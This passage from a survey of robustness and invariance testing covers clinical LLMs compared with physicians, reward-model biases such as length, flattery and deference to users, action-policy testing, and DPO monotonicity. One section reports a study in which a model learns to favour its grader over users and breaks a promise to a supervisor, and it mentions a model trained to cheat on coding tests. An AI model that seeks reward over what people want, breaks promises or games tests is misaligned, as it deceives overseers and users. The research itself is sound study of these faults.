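| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −10.4 | −15.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15.0 | −14.9 | −13.6 | −14.2 |
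| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.3 | −3.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |

One patient had found it difficult and painful to swallow for a week, and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The edited message asked whether it was "likely" a side effect and mentioned "some" difficulty. The physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests for both versions, but after the edit four of the five models recommended neither.

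The physicians' change of 0.8 points is not good evidence that they were steady, because the analysis kept only cases where their majority verdict had not changed. It did not select cases for the models in this way. In the cases it kept, the physicians' majority verdict is correct by definition, both before and after the edit, so only the number of dissenting physicians can vary.

The results for all cases are more informative about the physicians. After gender edits, their accuracy fell by 2.2 points, the same as Llama's and about one point less than GPT-4o's and MedGemma's. After colorful edits, the physicians lost about 5 points on each of the two datasets with such edits. Llama also lost about 5 on average, while GPT-4o lost about 10. This comparison is probably a little unfair to the physicians, because their readings of the original cases determined the correct answers and different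 physicians could read the edited versions. Even so, the evidence that models are less steady than physicians is strong for Qwen and DeepSeek, fairly strong for GPT-4o when the tone changes, and weak for Llama.

MedGemma's small change in accuracy does not show that its answers were stable, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. If a model gets 74 of 100 cases right, and an edit makes ten of those answers wrong and corrects nine others, its accuracy falls by only one point although 19 answers changed. This offsetting is more likely to hide instability in a model that starts with many wrong answers. Flip rates (the share of answers that changed) for the physicians and the models would have made the comparison clearer.

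The experiment also can't show that the models responded to gender, because it had no paraphrase baseline. DeepSeek's results suggest that many of its answers changed for another reason. On stable cases, its accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell by 21 to 24 points after each of the four edits, although a gender swap and a more hesitant tone have little in common. DeepSeek may have reacted to any rewriting, or the edited cases may have differed from the originals in some unintended way.

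### Bias and unreliability are separate faults

Yang and colleagues ask whether gender affects a model more than a rewording of similar size does, while Gourabathina and colleagues ask whether an edit affects models more than it affects doctors. Because the questions differ, both groups could be right about the same model, as these invented flip rates show.

| | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | Does gender matter more than wording? | Less steady than doctors? |
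|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5% | 5% | No | |
| Model A | 15% | 14% | Hardly | Yes |
| Model B | 5% | 1% | Yes | No |

Model A would pass the comparison with paraphrases, but a hospital should not use it, because one patient in seven would get different advice after a harmless change of wording. Model B changes its advice after a gender swap only as often as the doctors do, but most of those changes are due to gender. A hospital needs to compare the effect of a gender swap with both the effect of paraphrases and the doctors' own changes to catch both faults.

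Relying on the paraphrase baseline alone would also favour unreliable models. The more a model reacts to wording, the larger an effect of gender has to be before it exceeds the baseline. A developer could turn a failed bias test into a pass by making the model more sensitive to wording.

Sensitivity to wording can also lead to unequal treatment, because people write differently. Gourabathina and colleagues chose hesitant and emotional language partly because earlier research had linked these styles to underrepresented patients and to worse care. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of edited patient messages, found that non-clinical changes made models less accurate in ways that reduced the care patients received, with differences between genders. If a model recommends less care whenever a patient sounds unsure, groups that write this way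 more often will receive less care, even if the model ignores every mention of gender and race. A paraphrase baseline could hide this too, since many paraphrases might change how sure the patient sounds.

A single experiment could address both questions by giving doctors and models the same original, gender-swapped and paraphrased cases. It would show how much more a model's answers change when the patient's gender is swapped than when the case is only paraphrased, and whether doctors' answers show a similar difference. The MedPerturb study and *Sense and Sensitivity* included human readers but didn't test paraphrases. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrases only on models.

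## Tests on reward models and action policies

Doctors and lenders read a classifier's output themselves, but the output of a reward model goes into training another model. A reward model is a classifier that has learned from pairs of answers to the same request, each labelled with the answer people preferred. It gives any answer a score, called the reward. The gap between two rewards determines the predicted chance that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

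P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Under the Bradley-Terry model commonly used to train reward models, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that earn high rewards. If flattery raises the reward, the language model learns to flatter. Reward models therefore need directional tests for features that should affect the reward, such as correctness, and invariance tests for features that should not, such as padding.

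Correctness is easiest to test in mathematics. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answer of a worked solution from right to wrong, which should lower the reward, and from wrong to right, which should raise it. This edit changes only a few characters, whereas making an answer longer or more flattering requires rewriting the whole text, which changes other features too.

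### Rewriting an answer twice

A tester could avoid rewriting by comparing the average reward of long answers with that of short ones. But long answers may also be more accurate or better formatted, and the averages cannot separate these effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite each answer with one feature reversed and everything else unchanged. GPT-4o often corrected typos as well, without being asked. They dealt with this by rewriting twice:

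1. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to reverse the feature, for example from long to short.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to restore the feature, from short back to long.
3. The tester compares the rewards of the two rewrites and ignores the original.

The rewriter has now corrected the typos in both texts, so the effect of the correction cancels out. Paraphrase baselines measure the effect of rewording but don't remove it.

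Reber and colleagues checked the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews received the following rewards.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

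Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the true effect is zero, which is what comparing the two rewrites gives. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimates from single rewriting and from simple averages moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

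On leading reward models of the time, simple averages showed a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Much of the reported "length bias" may therefore have come from the test data. One model, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct an earlier model's biases, including a bias towards length. Double rewriting showed less improvement on length than the averages had suggested, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

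The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to that of the feature. Suppose the rewriter adds useful examples whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes them whenever it shortens one. The effect of the examples then does not cancel out, and the method counts a reward for examples as a reward for length. The result is also an average, so opposite effects in different answers can offset each other, as in an average response curve.

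### Length, flattery and hedging

Even a real effect of length is not necessarily a fault, because people sometimes want a longer answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used human judgements to set the expected direction. They used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared these judgements with the choices of four reward models and three now-superseded language models acting as judges.

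The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The models chose the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. A tester who looked only at effect size would have wrongly identified list formatting as the worst fault.

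Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured correct answers more strongly when they were padded to almost three times their length. Several newer ones penalised the padding, sometimes so much that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

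Fein and colleagues also tested whether a user's opinion affects the reward. They kept only the questions on which a reward model already ranked the right answer first, then added the user's suggestion to each one.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
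| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% and 100%. All five models sometimes stopped ranking an answer first because the user suggested a wrong one. DeBERTa also stopped ranking the right answer first in about 40% of cases where the user had suggested that answer. Deference to the user cannot explain this, so some of DeBERTa's 63.3% probably reflects sensitivity to any added text.

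Other tests confirm that wording affects reward models' scores. In *DynaCF* (2026), a tester rewrites the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer while keeping its content, and counts a flip if its reward drops below that of the rejected answer. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how much ranking accuracy falls when the inputs are transformed in 28 ways. Accuracy often fell below chance. Of seven classifier-type reward models, the one most accurate on the original inputs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

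### Features nobody thought to test

All these tests start from a list of features that researchers already suspect the model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to read two answers with different rewards and propose what the reward model had responded to. It then tested each proposal in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-reward answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-reward answer should lower that answer's reward.

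Testing both directions guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits. With such a rewriter, any proposal would pass when the feature is added but would tend to fail when the feature is removed. GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training an explainer on the test results raised this to between 38% and 48%. Even after training, more than half of the proposals failed although they described real differences between the answers, so explanations guessed from reading two answers need to be tested by editing.

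Removing a biased feature can cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. As in the asthma example, when a constraint blocked one feature, the model used a correlated one instead.

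Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training produces new answers unlike those in the set. A tester has to train a model on the repaired reward, or at least use that reward to select among many answers, and then measure several features of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the bias had gone.

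### Making a situation easier

A policy is a program that chooses one action after another, for example to drive a car or land a spacecraft. Clinical agents that look up a patient's chart also act in steps, but testers scored only their final advice. A driving policy is hard to judge by counting its crashes, because some are unavoidable and identifying those would require knowing the best possible way to drive.

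*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing two situations, one of which is easier. Suppose a policy drives safely along a busy road, but crashes when the tester removes one car and replays the same random events. The policy is at fault, because repeating its earlier actions would have avoided the crash.

The argument also works with probabilities. Let F(s) be the policy's chance of failing from situation s, and F*(s) the lowest chance that any policy could achieve. If t is easier than s, then F*(t) ≤ F*(s). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from t than from s, then

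F*(t) ≤ F*(s) ≤ F(s) < F(t)

so the policy fails from t more often than it has to. The tester never needs to calculate F*.

Eniser and colleagues tested neural-network policies in three simple computer games. The basic search took situations where the policy failed, made each one harder in up to 500 ways, and counted a fault if the policy succeeded in a harder version. The table gives the average number of faults over eight runs of up to 24 hours each, with random events held fixed.

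| Game | What makes a situation easier | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: drive along a two-lane road | Removing a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft on its legs | Lowering the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker: walk over rough terrain | Smoothing the terrain | 13.3 |

All three policies were well trained and earned high average scores. In Highway, the researchers could compute the true number of faults among the situations tested. It was 79.8, and the test found 89% of them. They also counted situations from which the policy failed more often than necessary over many random events, and found 553.2 out of 588.7. In LunarLander, at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so simply counting crashes would have been badly misleading.

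The counts cannot be used to rank the three policies because they depend on how the search works. The search normally discards situations that are too similar to earlier ones. Without that filter, the LunarLander count rose from 59.1 to 336.2.

The test also assumes that the easier situation is in fact easier. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one cannot make the rest more dangerous. On a real road, another driver might speed up into the gap. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives the comparisons automatically for planning problems, which removes some of this guesswork. *Gimitest* (2026), a general tool for testing policies, includes similar tests.

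### A fault without a wrong action

When a credit model lowers its estimate of a borrower's risk after another missed payment, the tester can point to the two outputs that conflict. A failed test of an action policy shows only that another sequence of actions would have succeeded, and it may be impossible to say which action was wrong.

A policy on the busy road might stay in the slow lane and arrive safely. With one car removed, it might move into the fast lane, then slow down and be hit from behind. Neither action alone caused the crash, because the policy would have been safe if it had changed lanes and kept its speed up, or slowed down in the slow lane.

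Requiring the policy to take the same action in both situations is too strict, since there may be several good ways to drive. It also catches fewer real faults, because a policy can start with the same action and go wrong later. In Highway, this requirement found 40.3 real faults, compared with 71.2 for comparing outcomes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) also relates situations to actions without assuming that any particular action is correct. Eniser and colleagues leave tracing a failure to specific decisions for future work.

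### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models also learn by reinforcement, with an automated grader scoring their work. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two look identical, and no edit to the task will show which one the model learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead of the task.

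They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and users want the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI system behaves, so the model cannot simply imitate them. The measure is

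gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and users do not) − (rate when users want it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model gives the grader more weight than the other party. Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, so that an effect is still visible when rates are near 0% or 100%. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model might ignore both parties or give them equal weight.

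The researchers found that they had to set the two parties against each other. In early trials, they changed the model's beliefs about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

They applied the method to OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded, at four stages of a training run that had no safety training. They contrasted the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three, while the gaps among those three changed little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

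One experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
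| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the large gap therefore comes from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty would presumably disappear if the copy came to believe that the grader had changed.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other tests it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result. Comparisons between stages are safer, because a constant bias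 would affect every stage. The method also gave a plausible result on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If a tester used it on a new model and found no gap, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or had failed to absorb the documents.

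### Whether training on a preference has the intended effect

The word "monotonicity" has another meaning in work on human preferences. The tests so far change an input or a belief and look at the output. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether adding a human preference for answer y over answer z to the training data raises y relative to z. A model could pass this test and still reward flattery if people preferred flattery.

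Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They recorded each answer's score before and after each training step. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

This can happen because the two scores depend on the same parameters. Let g_y and g_z be the gradients of the two scores, which show how each score responds to a small change in every parameter. A training step moves the parameters in the direction g_y − g_z. Suppose there are two parameters, with g_y = (1, 0) and g_z = (2, 1), so the step is in the direction (−1, −1). Up to a common factor, the scores change by

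change in y's score = (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = −1

change in z's score = (−1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = −3

Both scores fall, but z's falls further, so y gains two points on z. In general, for a small enough step, the difference changes in proportion to the squared length of g_y − g_z, which cannot be negative. But the score of y itself falls whenever the dot product of g_y and g_z exceeds the squared length of g_y, which can easily happen when the two answers share much of their wording.

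Bareilles and colleagues prove which forms of the property hold once training reaches a minimum of its loss, the quantity training reduces.

| Property after adding "y is better than z" | Status |
|---|---|
| y's score does not fall relative to z's, for a comparison with very small weight | Guaranteed for DPO and many similar methods, at a well-behaved minimum |
| The same, for comparisons of any weight | Guaranteed under strong convexity, for example with suitably regularised scores that are linear in the parameters |
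| y's own score does not fall and z's does not rise | Not guaranteed in general, and very unlikely for language models |
| y's own probability does not fall and z's does not rise | Not guaranteed in general, and unlikely for language models |

At a "well-behaved" minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so a slight change in the data moves the solution only slightly. Neural networks do not generally satisfy the convexity condition, so for language models the proof covers only small changes. All four properties hold for a model that stores a separate score for every answer, but such a model learns nothing about answers outside its training data.

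Even when the guarantee holds, a third answer can gain probability. Suppose y is preferred to z, and nobody has compared a third answer, w, with anything. The scores of y, z and w start at 2, 1 and 1, which a language model turns into probabilities of 58%, 21% and 21%. After training, the scores are 1.5, 0 and 2. The model is now 4.5 times as likely to write y as z, up from 2.7 times, as intended. But the probability of y has fallen to 35%, and w is now the most likely answer, at 57%.
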